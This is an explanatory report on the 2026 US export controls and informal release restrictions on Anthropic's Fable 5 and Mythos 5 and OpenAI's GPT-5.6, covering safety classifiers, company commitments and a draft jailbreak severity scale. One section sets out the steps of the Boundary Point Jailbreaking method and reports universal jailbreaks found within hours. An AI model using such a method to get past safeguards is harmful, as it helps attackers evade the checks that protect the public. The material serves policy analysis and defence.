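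Organisations on the list couldn't count on staying there. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", Axios reported.

### The new classifier

To release Fable 5 again, Anthropic worked with the government on an improved safety classifier targeting the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the new classifier stops more than 99% of attempts that use the reported technique. Attempts that get through may yield some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. As before, blocked requests go to Claude Opus 4.8.

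In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. Someone who tries Amazon's technique on Fable 5 today may therefore get much the same help from Opus 4.8, the weaker model, unless its safeguards block the request. So the new classifier is useful mainly if the technique also worked on harder flaws, which Anthropic's tests did not establish.

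The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. A programmer who asks why a function crashes may get an answer from Opus 4.8 instead of the model she chose. Anthropic says its classifiers aren't meant to block harmless uses such as debugging, and that it will keep refining the classifiers. It gave no figure for the increase in false alarms.

The 99% figure applies to one technique, and attackers can look for others. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* described the fix as "a single safety filter tuned to block one technique". CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from a Washington think tank, explains why new techniques keep appearing. Someone attacking a commercial model can't look inside it, and a flat refusal doesn't reveal how close an attempt came to working. In February 2026 the UK's AI Security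 Institute published a way around this problem, called Boundary Point Jailbreaking:

1. The attacker takes a large batch of forbidden requests and garbles them at random until the safeguards let some of them through. The share that gets through serves as a score.
2. The attacker adds some text to every request and keeps adjusting it to raise the score, while gradually removing the garbling.
3. At the end the requests are perfectly readable, and the added text gets them past the safeguards. It often works on other requests too.

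Attackers do not always succeed quickly. CNAS also cites a test that Anthropic reported in January, in which its defences held out against universal jailbreaks for more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts. But in April the UK institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. It also found a jailbreak for Fable 5 that worked in single exchanges within hours, and extended it to long, multi-step tasks within days.

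Fable 5 could still be jailbroken when Commerce lifted the controls, so officials must have had another reason. They may have come to accept Anthropic's view that a narrow jailbreak is tolerable. They may also have cared more about Anthropic's promises than about the patch.

### The letter of 30 June

Lutnick wrote to Brown again on 30 June. He said Anthropic had taken steps "in close coordination with the US government" to address the risks, according to Frenkel and Swanson of The New York Times, who saw the letter. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export either model or to transfer it within a foreign country.

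Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on Wednesday 1 July, in its own apps and on its developer platform. Cloud providers such as AWS were to follow as soon as possible. Until 7 July, subscribers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on the model, and after that they had to buy credits.

The licence requirement lasted 18 days, from 12 June to 30 June, but Fable 5's users regained access only after 19 days, on 1 July. Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion LegalTech, wrote that the models were offline for 18 days. That figure is one day too short for Fable 5 and too long for the organisations that Lutnick cleared to use Mythos 5 on 26 June.

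Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, thanked companies in a post that day for helping to carry out President Trump's executive order on AI. She treated the voluntary order and Lutnick's export controls as parts of one policy.

### What Anthropic promised

Lutnick listed three commitments by Anthropic in his letter. The company had agreed to look for security risks in the models and deal with them proactively. Thomas and colleagues reported that it would also work "diligently" with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and would tell the government about malicious activity. Neither side has published more specific terms.

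Anthropic's own announcement that day was much more detailed. It set out four commitments, some of which continued existing work with the government and some of which were new:

- **Early access.** Government testers get the models and their safeguards before a broad release, and Anthropic's technical staff work alongside them.
- **Reports on jailbreaks.** Anthropic quickly investigates significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, notifies officials and shares the new safeguards so that they can test them. It also sends them its reports on hackers and other threats before publication, and joins the clearinghouse for software flaws that the executive order set up.
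- **Joint research.** Anthropic creates teams to work on the government's priorities and provides "a significant compute allocation", meaning computing power for tests and research.
- **A shared standard.** Anthropic works with officials and other developers on a voluntary standard for security and testing, and contributes its own tests and tools.

The executive order covers only hacking ability, but Anthropic offered early access to any model that "materially" advances the frontier in an area relevant to national security, which could include biology. Anthropic didn't say how many weeks testers would get or how much computing power it would provide.

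Spencer Fane's lawyers read the four commitments as the working details of the three in the letter. Both lists include reporting misuse, but Anthropic didn't say which of its four commitments it had made to Commerce as a condition of releasing its models again. If it cut the computing power for joint research next year, for example, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had broken the deal or just changed a programme.

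### The right to bring the controls back

Lutnick ended the letter by reserving the right to reimpose a licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". In his letter of 26 June he had mentioned only a change of circumstances.

The clause adds little to Commerce's legal powers. Commerce had claimed the power to send the June order without any earlier agreement, and it could make the same claim again. If the order went beyond the law, a clause in a letter would not make such an order lawful. The clause matters because it links Anthropic's commitments to the threat of another order. Anthropic had just lost its two best models in an evening, so it had every reason to treat the commitments as conditions for staying on the market, even though no law required them.

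It is also unclear what would count as breaking the commitments. Spencer Fane pointed out that the letter sets no criteria for reimposing the controls and doesn't guarantee notice, a hearing or an appeal. If a researcher reported a narrow jailbreak of Fable 5, and Anthropic judged it minor and took three days to fix it, an official could call the delay a failure to address security risks proactively. Anthropic could call it sensible prioritising, and it has said that it expects many minor jailbreaks. The published terms wouldn't settle the disagreement. The commitments also cover future models, so a dispute over an unreleased model could lead to renewed controls on one that customers already use.

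Commerce has reasons to be careful with this power. Using it again would cut off the same customers and might bring the lawsuit that Anthropic avoided in June. It is also reasonable for officials to keep some discretion to respond to unforeseen jailbreaks, but they could have done so and still promised to put their evidence in writing.

Neither letter protected customers. Spencer Fane noted that the suspension was awkward for them under typical contracts, because it was much longer than the outages suppliers give credits for but perhaps too short to justify ending the contract. It advised companies to make AI suppliers promise to tell them promptly about any export control order, and to show that they can switch to another model.

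### A severity scale for jailbreaks

In July, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for rating jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Spencer Fane compared it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first. A shared scale would help most in a dispute like the one in June, when Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and officials called it a national security threat.

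The draft has five levels of Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS): CJS-0 (none), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four criteria and adds up the scores to get a level. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise, the assessor can't lower the level but can raise it, for instance because the jailbreak exposed a critical flaw in widely used software or because no fix is likely soon.

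The last column of this table applies the criteria to Amazon's finding. It is an illustration based on public descriptions of the finding, not an official rating.

| Criterion | Low score | High score | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output speeds up even experts | 0, because weaker models matched the results |
| Breadth | Works on a single flaw | Works on many targets and kinds of attack | Low to middling: several flaws, one exploit demonstration |
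| Ease of weaponisation | Takes skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try | Probably low: the researchers needed several manual steps |
| Discoverability | Takes specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public | Low: Amazon shared its report privately |

The finding is rated CJS-0 because of the first row alone. Even if a sceptic gave it a point or two for capability gain, it would probably still rate near the bottom of the scale, because its other scores are also low.

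But the zero comes from Anthropic's tests on the flaws in Amazon's report. If the NSA really found that all of Fable 5's guardrails could be removed, the capability gain would be close to the maximum of 4 and the breadth would also be high. The scale wouldn't have ended the June dispute, but it would have shown the need to test the same technique on flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find.

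Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a flaw in a very widely used logging tool, to show why the first criterion matters. A jailbroken model would have received a serious rating for finding the flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, but would score zero for finding it today because every scanner now detects it.

This is the right comparison for deciding whether to withdraw one model, since withdrawing it achieves little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. It works less well for judging the danger from the whole industry. Once several companies sell models that can hack at an expert level when jailbroken, a new jailbreak of any one of them adds little and so scores close to zero, even if the total danger has grown. Anthropic also had an obvious interest in a scale on which the June jailbreak scores zero.

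CNAS had proposed four criteria for assessing jailbreaks on 26 June. Three roughly match Anthropic's: how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on, how dangerous the results are, and how many people can get hold of it. The fourth is whether the jailbreak works only in a single exchange or also in long tasks that the model does by itself. Anthropic's draft has no separate criterion for that, although the company had trained Fable 5's classifiers with particular attention to such tasks.

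CNAS also proposed that the government assess reported jailbreaks itself. The NSA and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, would reproduce each one, try it on other companies' models and choose a response in proportion to the risk, from a patch to cutting off public access. If officials had worked this way in June, they would have independently tested Anthropic's claim that other models could do the same.

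Anthropic says it will start putting temporary fixes in place for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity. Its example is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. That would be very late to start, so presumably it means to act quickly in less extreme cases too. It is setting up a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and has invited outside researchers to submit jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws.

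### Who got Mythos 5 afterwards

From 30 June, export controls no longer stopped Anthropic from giving Mythos 5 to foreign partners. But Anthropic's announcement that day mentioned restored access only for the US organisations approved on 26 June. The company was still coordinating with the government on extending access to other Glasswing partners in the US and abroad. The government therefore still had a say in who could use Mythos 5 after dropping the licence requirement.

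Anthropic first widened access to Mythos 5 indirectly. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced on 21 August that the model now powered Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders* reported that the tool was open to Enterprise customers as a public trial. These customers received scan results but could not give the model other instructions, so Anthropic could offer the tool to far more companies than it would trust with the model itself. Anthropic also planned to put Mythos 5 into other firms' security products, and it set up a $35 million fund for securing open-source software.

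On 6 October Anthropic began letting security teams apply for direct access. Its expanded Cyber Verification Program has three tiers of access and covers Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5. Glasswing's existing members moved to a tier called Specialized Access. The next version is also open to vetted life scientists through a separate programme, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The general public still gets only the Fable versions, which have stronger safeguards.

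## The limited release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request

OpenAI held back its GPT-5.6 models for about two weeks because the government asked it to, though it received no order. On 26 June, the day Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 organisations. The public got access on 9 July.

### The request

OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. It had also shown the White House what the new model could do. Two White House offices that don't issue licences, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Office of the National Cyber Director, asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to a small set of government-approved partners while the administration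 built its framework for testing new models. Axios called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

On Wednesday 24 June OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Lutnick. Axios' source said that Lutnick wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) cited sources who said that Lutnick called Altman to warn him against a public release without that approval. Lutnick had signed the letter to Anthropic twelve days earlier.

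Lutnick may have stressed "all" the agencies because Anthropic's side was saying that the government had approved Fable 5 before Commerce restricted it.

Altman told his staff about the limited preview the same day, as The Information first reported. In a memo on Thursday, he wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". He hoped for a general release a "couple of weeks later" and said OpenAI had told the government that it did not want to release models this way in the long term.

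### Who got the models

OpenAI announced the preview on Friday in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). It covered all three models in the GPT‑5.6 family. Sol is the most capable, Terra is a cheaper model for everyday work, and Luna is the fastest and cheapest.

Customers could use the models through the API or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, but not ChatGPT. There was no application form or waiting list, according to the help page *A preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna*. OpenAI contacted the organisations it had selected, all of which already had an account representative at the company. Security professionals in its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, who had gone through identity checks to use its models for cyber defence, did not automatically get access.

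Some early testers lost access to a model they were already using. Theo Browne, who runs the chatbot platform T3 Chat, wrote in a post that he "quickly started to go insane without it" (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026).

Quartz, citing Bloomberg, reported that there were 20 launch partners and that some would get access through Amazon's Bedrock platform. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* noted that OpenAI didn't disclose who the partners were or what kinds of organisations they were.

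OpenAI described the vetting more mildly in public than Altman did in his memo. The announcement said only that the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reported that executives at a briefing that day said they had sent officials a list and received feedback, but couldn't share how the White House was deciding. Feedback could mean anything from a comment to a veto. However, Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that customers needed government clearance before using Sol, which is consistent with the memo.

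The executives expected to add more customers the following week, including some outside the United States. All the organisations that Lutnick approved for Mythos 5 that Friday were American.

### What OpenAI reported about hacking ability

OpenAI rates its models under its Preparedness Framework, internal rules that link a model's dangerous abilities to the safeguards it needs. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates all three models High for cybersecurity, below the top level, Critical.

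A High model removes a bottleneck for attackers, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A Critical model can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and write working exploits for them without human help. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attacks on such targets when given only a broad goal.

OpenAI tested whether Sol was Critical by giving it the source code of widely used and well-defended programs, including browsers, and letting it follow many leads at once over several days. A crash counted only as a lead until Sol produced reproducible evidence that an attacker could exploit the flaw. Sol found credible flaws in how programs handle memory and built some components of exploits, in one case from a flaw that GPT-5.5 had only been able to use to cause a crash. But it never built a complete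 working exploit by itself. OpenAI thought the main obstacle was judgement, such as deciding which leads deserved more work.

The government may still have had reason to worry, because Critical is a very high bar. OpenAI also wrote that no benchmark can capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools, and it gave this uncertainty as one reason for a phased release.

Officials were comparing GPT-5.6 with Anthropic's models. Axios' source said the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, by Gold of CNN, cites a source who said OpenAI and the administration both regarded it as "on par" with Mythos. OpenAI's results on ExploitBench, which tests models on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, partly support this. Sol scored 73.5% and Mythos Preview 74.2%, and Sol wrote only about a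 third as much text. But ExploitBench gives the model known flaws and awards points for partial progress. On real software, Mythos Preview had chained several Linux flaws into a full takeover, while Sol produced no complete chain of exploits in OpenAI's tests.

Outside testers disagreed about how much more dangerous Sol was than GPT-5.5, an already public model that OpenAI had also rated High. Irregular, a security lab that tests AI models, judged Sol's hacking ability equal to GPT-5.5's or slightly better. On its test of finding and exploiting unknown flaws in current products, Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges and GPT-5.5 solved 11 of 205. Sol found serious flaws in widely used systems, but GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe of them.

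The UK's AI Security Institute found a bigger difference between Sol and GPT-5.5. Sol completed the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network in seven of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in two. The institute concluded that Sol could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it was inside them and had been told to attack. It cautioned that its simulated networks were smaller and simpler than real ones.

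If Irregular is right, it is hard to see why Sol's customers needed government vetting when anyone could use GPT-5.5. The British result supports the officials better, although ten attempts per model is a small sample. The case for restricting Luna was the weakest, since Luna did worse than GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's internal hacking challenges. Officials may not have insisted on including it, however, as OpenAI may have preferred to launch the three models together.

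OpenAI's safeguards resemble those on Fable 5. OpenAI trains the models to refuse forbidden requests, and classifiers check each answer as the model writes it. In riskier cases the system can pause while a larger model reviews the conversation. OpenAI also looks for patterns across a customer's conversations, because a series of requests can reveal an attack that no single request would. Before the preview, it used more than 700,000 hours of computing to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, about 80 years of work for one A100, a common AI chip.

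### Testing, clearance and general release

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, did further tests during the preview. OpenAI sent technical experts to stay in Washington and answer officials' questions, according to Axios' *Scoop*. On Tuesday 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had approved the release, and late that night OpenAI announced the launch date. Deutsche Welle and other outlets reported the approval on 8 July (Holmberg, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, 2026). Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* reported that OpenAI expanded the preview worldwide in the meantime. The general release followed on Thursday 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. OpenAI hasn't said when it would have launched without the request, so the delay the request caused may have been shorter or longer than 13 days.

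Altman said on the day of the release that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with officials, who included Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He didn't say what they were, as Smillie (2026) noted in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*

Stricter blocking may be one of Altman's changes, although OpenAI could have decided on it without any pressure from officials. On 26 June the company said it expected feedback from the preview to help it reduce unnecessary blocks, but on 9 July it announced a "more conservative approach". Sol's cyber safeguards now block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models, and users who run into them can retry on a weaker model. The *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), published two weeks earlier, did not include this in its list of the most important facts about GPT-5.6's safety.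 Anthropic made a similar trade-off when it accepted more false alarms on Fable 5.

### Whether OpenAI could have refused

A White House official objected to Axios' report of government approval. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, adding that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". The official pointed out that the executive order of 2 June made testing voluntary and ruled out mandatory licensing.

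This is right as a statement of law. Nobody had sent OpenAI a letter or threatened it with fines, and the agencies hadn't finished designing the voluntary review. OpenAI also had its own reasons to go slowly with a model it considered a big step up in hacking ability. Anthropic had chosen a limited release for Mythos Preview in April. The Next Web's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* added that the arrangement gave OpenAI political cover, since the company would be harder to blame for a model released with the government's involvement. Altman afterwards called the talks a "collaborative back and forth" and said government testing was good if the process was "understandable, fair and quick".

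But OpenAI had just seen Commerce force Anthropic's two best models offline in an evening, and Lutnick, who signed that order, was now telling Altman to get the agencies' approval. It is hard to explain why Lutnick wanted that approval if it was not required. At the beginning of June, Altman had also been in Washington to argue against requiring government approval for new models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026). He wanted Congress to give Commerce more money for testing instead. Three weeks later, OpenAI was waiting for approval of both its model and its customers.

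Critics thought the government had created a licensing system without passing a law. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, called it "informal" licensing "with no consistent rules". Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab had already called the government's approach a "backdoor licensing regime". Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute compared the threat of export controls to a sword of Damocles hanging over every lab, and expected companies to delay new models because of it.

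In its announcement, OpenAI said that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders and partners abroad. The company said it was going along with the request because this was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks", while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for later models. If OpenAI had felt free to launch immediately, it wouldn't have needed such a path, so it evidently expected that ignoring the request would delay the models further or harm the company in some other way.

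The request was legally voluntary, but OpenAI had little practical freedom to refuse. Without the request, it might well have started with a small group of customers, but it would have been much less likely to let officials vet each one.

The restrictions also divided Trump's allies. David Sacks, who had publicly blamed Anthropic for the order of 12 June, wrote of the president's pro-innovation strategy, "We deviate from that strategy at our peril," in a post quoted in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

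### The two restrictions compared

The informal request to OpenAI went further than the formal order on Anthropic's models in one respect, because officials vetted American customers directly. Commerce's order had cut off Americans only indirectly, through a rule about foreigners.

A request is also harder to challenge than an order. Legion LegalTech could sue over the order because there was a letter signed by Lutnick. A company that wanted GPT-5.6 and wasn't on the list had no published criteria to dispute, and the White House denied that it had approved or refused anything.

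However, holding a model back before launch disrupts customers far less than removing it afterward. Nobody except the early testers had yet come to depend on GPT-5.6, whereas businesses had already built Fable 5 into their products when it became unavailable.

| | Anthropic: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI: GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Export control letter from the Commerce Secretary, backed by criminal and civil penalties | Request from two White House offices, with no order or stated penalty |
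| Stage of release | Three days after launch | Before launch |
| Who was excluded | By law, foreign persons and anyone abroad; in practice, everyone | Everyone except about 20 organisations at first |
| Stated reason | Risk that foreign military intelligence would get the models; officials also cited Amazon's jailbreak | Security concerns while the government built a testing framework; a source cited "Mythos-like" capability |
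| Duration | Licence requirement: 18 days (12 to 30 June). Selected organisations regained Mythos 5 on 26 June, and the public regained Fable 5 on 1 July | 13 days from limited preview to general release (26 June to 9 July) |
| How it ended | Commerce withdrew the requirement by letter and reserved the right to restore it | A source reported a green light after CAISI's tests; the White House denied that permission was needed |
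| What the company conceded | A new classifier, and promises to look for security risks, work on protocols with the government and report malicious activity | A staged launch, government vetting of preview customers, and "many changes" that Altman didn't describe |

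## Ratcliffe's nuclear comparison, and whether restricting access reduces the risk

CIA director John Ratcliffe compared frontier models to nuclear weapons on 30 June, at an Amazon Web Services conference in Washington. The Commerce Department lifted its export controls on Anthropic's models the same day, but news agencies still reported the remark as a defence of the restrictions.

### What Ratcliffe said

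*Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (Ratcliffe, 2026), which the CIA posted on 16 July, gives the speech as prepared for delivery. Most of it is about how the CIA buys and uses technology. A major purchase used to take up to 24 months, plus at least nine more for a security assessment. The agency now aims to complete most purchases within six months, and it had made nearly 400 purchases in half a year. Ratcliffe also described a new office to deal with companies and a reorganisation that gave cybersecurity more weight.

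He then said that progress in AI tools around the world would keep raising the stakes in the competition with America's adversaries. He said he had discussed "these frontier AI models" with many of President Trump's national security and economic advisers, and that it would "not be misplaced" to call their capabilities "akin to digital nuclear weapons". In the next sentence he promised to do everything possible to "deliver top tools to our officers". He said the CIA would take "smart risks" because no approach to new technology is risk-free.

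In context, Ratcliffe used the comparison to argue that the CIA should adopt AI quickly. The prepared text doesn't mention the export controls, Anthropic or GPT-5.6. The closest it comes is Ratcliffe's statement that Trump was determined not to let adversaries "steal and manipulate America's advancements". That statement is about theft and doesn't address who should be allowed to use a model that is on sale.

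Ratcliffe's spoken wording differed slightly from the prepared text, which presents the comparison as something that came up among Trump's advisers. *Dos activos estratégicos que requieren control*, which Argentina's defence university (UNDEF) reposted from an English-language article, quotes him as saying that he and the other advisers were "talking about the impact" of the models. He then made the comparison in a separate sentence, so it could be his opinion alone.

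### How the remark became a defence of the controls

AFP published *CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons* (2026) that evening. TechOrbit's *مقارنة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالأسلحة النووية*, on an Arabic-language news aggregator, reproduces an English sentence, probably AFP's, that calls the remark "a tacit defense of the Trump administration's recent hard line" on releasing powerful AI.

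The word "tacit" at least signalled that Ratcliffe hadn't mentioned the policy, but other outlets dropped it. Thanh Hà wrote in a Vietnamese newspaper article, *Advanced AI is likened to digital nuclear weapons*, that Ratcliffe was "thereby defending" the administration's stance. The French article *Le directeur de la CIA place l'IA avancée au même rang* described him as justifying the tighter controls. *Digital nuclear weapons*, published in the Romanian newspaper Bursa and credited to AFP, reported Ratcliffe as saying that the effect of AI on security "justifies an unprecedented level of control and surveillance", but his prepared text contains nothing like that.

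Other reporters covered the speech as news about the CIA. The Record's *CIA chief highlights major shifts in agency’s tech approach* presented it as a progress report on reform. *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) and the Washington Examiner's *John Ratcliffe fast-tracks adoption of AI within CIA* (2026) both emphasized adoption in their headlines. Insurance Journal reported a warning that the United States must move fast because its rivals are also pursuing AI. It also combined two phrases that Ratcliffe had used separately, writing that the "digital nuclear weapons" were "rewriting the reality of conflict". In the prepared text, the second phrase comes much earlier and refers to quantum computing and biotechnology as well as AI.

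The agencies' reading has some basis. Washington had spent 18 days arguing about two frontier models when Ratcliffe referred to "these frontier AI models", and the restrictions had come largely from economic officials such as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. If those officials were comparing the models to nuclear weapons in private, that helps explain why they acted so abruptly. But that makes the remark evidence of how the administration was thinking, not an argument that the controls were right. Sun Media's *中情局長喻尖端AI為數位核武 美政府管制模型引爭議* (2026), from Taiwan, more cautiously said only that the remark echoed the controls.

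Commerce imposed the export controls on 12 June, 18 days before Ratcliffe made his comparison. OECD's *CIA Director Compares Advanced AI to Digital Nuclear Weapons* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, wrongly states that the government imposed them "in response" to the comparison.

Ratcliffe explained the comparison better when he repeated it in December. According to Enikos' *CIA* (2026), a Greek report that drew on the Associated Press, he told the Reagan National Defense Forum in California on 5 December that nuclear weapons had given the United States a strategic advantage that shaped the balance of power for decades. He argued that whoever wins today's technology race will lead the world.

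That version supports two conflicting policies. If AI is a source of national power, the United States should build and use it as fast as it can, which is what Ratcliffe told the CIA to do. It should also keep the best AI from rivals, which was Lutnick's stated aim. Whether restricting access helps keep AI from rivals depends on how closely AI models resemble nuclear weapons in practice.

### How much damage the models could do

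A single nuclear weapon can destroy a city in seconds. A hacking model causes harm less directly, because after it finds a flaw and perhaps writes an exploit, someone still has to attack a target that hasn't fixed the flaw. The victim can often restore its systems from backups.

The nearest thing to a digital weapon of mass destruction so far is probably NotPetya, a program that Russian military intelligence released in Ukraine in 2017. It spread around the world, shut down ports and factories, and cost about $10 billion by a White House estimate. It spread partly by using an exploit that the NSA had developed and then lost control of, which is a reason to take theft seriously and shows how dangerous a single good exploit can be. But Microsoft had released a patch for the underlying flaw three months before the attack. Even in the worst cases in cybersecurity, a fix tends to be available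 before the attack, and there is no equivalent for nuclear weapons.

The tests of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's Sol found serious dangers on a smaller scale, such as the takeover of a Linux machine or an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. These results would justify considerable caution, but they don't show that either model could cause destruction on a nuclear scale.

The best defence of the comparison is the number of possible attackers, rather than the size of any one attack. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and building one takes a state's resources. A model that is good at hacking could give thousands of small criminal gangs abilities that only intelligence agencies used to have. Attacks on hospitals and power grids can also kill people, and a flaw in a widely used program exposes all its users at once.

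The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, made a similar point on 22 June. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) warns that AI lowers barriers for attackers and shortens the time between discovering a flaw and exploiting it. The agencies expected frontier models to exceed industry's forecasts and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months."

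The warning deserves weight because five governments issued it jointly and six senior officials signed it, but it is weak evidence. The agencies named no model and gave no test results. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* observed that they cited no classified sources either, and that outside experts had been issuing much the same warning for months. CyberScoop also reported that the agencies expected hacking abilities like Fable 5's to be broadly available to the public within the year. That is plausible, but the agencies wrote about what frontier models would be able to do and didn't predict when the public would get them.

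The agencies told organisations to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, install patches faster, replace software that its makers no longer support, tighten logins and rehearse for a breach. They did not ask anyone to restrict access to the models. They admitted that these actions "are not new", and companies have been ignoring such advice for twenty years. A government would be unlikely to answer a nuclear threat this way. The difference is encouraging, because the advice works.

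### Whether access can be contained

Nuclear weapons spread slowly because they require plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Producing either takes large, expensive plants, which inspectors can look for. Even so, the American monopoly lasted only four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, with help from spies inside the American programme. Experts and officials look to that monopoly, among other episodes, for lessons about advanced AI, according to Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point.

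In AI, the closest equivalent of enriched uranium is the advanced chip. Governments can control chips much more easily than models, because only a few factories can make the best ones and customs officers can count them. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI’s Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared AI chips to nuclear weapons at Davos in January, before the June controls on the company's models.

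A finished model is a file, like the encryption program PGP. Techzine recalled the "Crypto Wars" of the 1990s, when US authorities investigated PGP's creator, Phil Zimmermann, for illegally exporting munitions. PGP had already spread over the internet by then, and prosecutors dropped the case in 1996. Fable 5 is easier to contain than PGP was, because customers never receive a copy. The order of 12 June worked in the narrow sense that Anthropic switched the model off in an evening.

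But it worked only on Anthropic's copy. The law firm Paul, Weiss wrote that Mythos was unlikely to remain unique, that action after release won't always succeed, particularly with open-weight models, and that Americans have little insight into what China has or will soon have. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and a letter from Commerce can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

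CyberScoop put open models about six to eight months behind the leading companies. If that held for hacking, an open model comparable to Mythos Preview would have arrived between October and December 2026, and one comparable to Fable 5 between December 2026 and February 2027. These dates are rough, because the lag describes models in general and hacking ability might spread faster or more slowly. In December 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese and still some months behind the best American ones, which is a short gap by the standards of arms control.

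Estimates of how far China trails the United States in AI vary. In January the head of Google DeepMind said Chinese technology was just months behind. In June Representative Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, said China was "just months, if not now weeks" from matching American frontier models. He was summarising what industry leaders had told his committee, and some of them may have had an interest in making the race sound close. Ratcliffe, who has access to US intelligence, said in December that the United States was ahead with the most powerful models but that China had narrowed the gap in some areas.

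Officials could answer that the lag isn't fixed. If Chinese developers catch up partly through distillation, cutting off foreign access should slow them down. This is the best argument for controlling access to a model that will have rivals anyway, but the limits would have to last a long time. The June controls lasted 18 days, less than a tenth of even a six-month lag, and didn't cover Anthropic's other models, which foreigners could still query.

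Restricting customers' access also doesn't prevent theft. Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). Someone who stole Fable 5's weights could run the model without its classifiers. The nuclear comparison is most useful here, because espionage helped the Soviet Union build its bomb sooner. Theft is also the danger that Ratcliffe mentioned in his speech. That danger is a reason to guard the laboratories, but the order of 12 June imposed no new security requirements on Anthropic's.

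### Whether defenders lose more than attackers

If rivals will catch up in a few months, the benefit of holding a model back is that it gives defenders time to patch vulnerabilities, which was the idea behind Project Glasswing. This benefit has no real nuclear counterpart, because testing a bomb doesn't make a city less vulnerable to one.

But the head start only helps if defenders have the model, and they didn't have Mythos 5 for two weeks in June. The letter of 26 June was much better designed, because it let vetted American organisations regain access while the public waited for Fable 5.

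Foreign defenders arguably didn't lose much even then, because software patches are distributed across borders. If an American software company uses Mythos 5 to find and fix a flaw in its own product, a hospital in Toronto that uses the product can get the patch without access to the model. A lot of the world's important software comes from American companies, so giving access to a list of American partners could protect many people who weren't on it.

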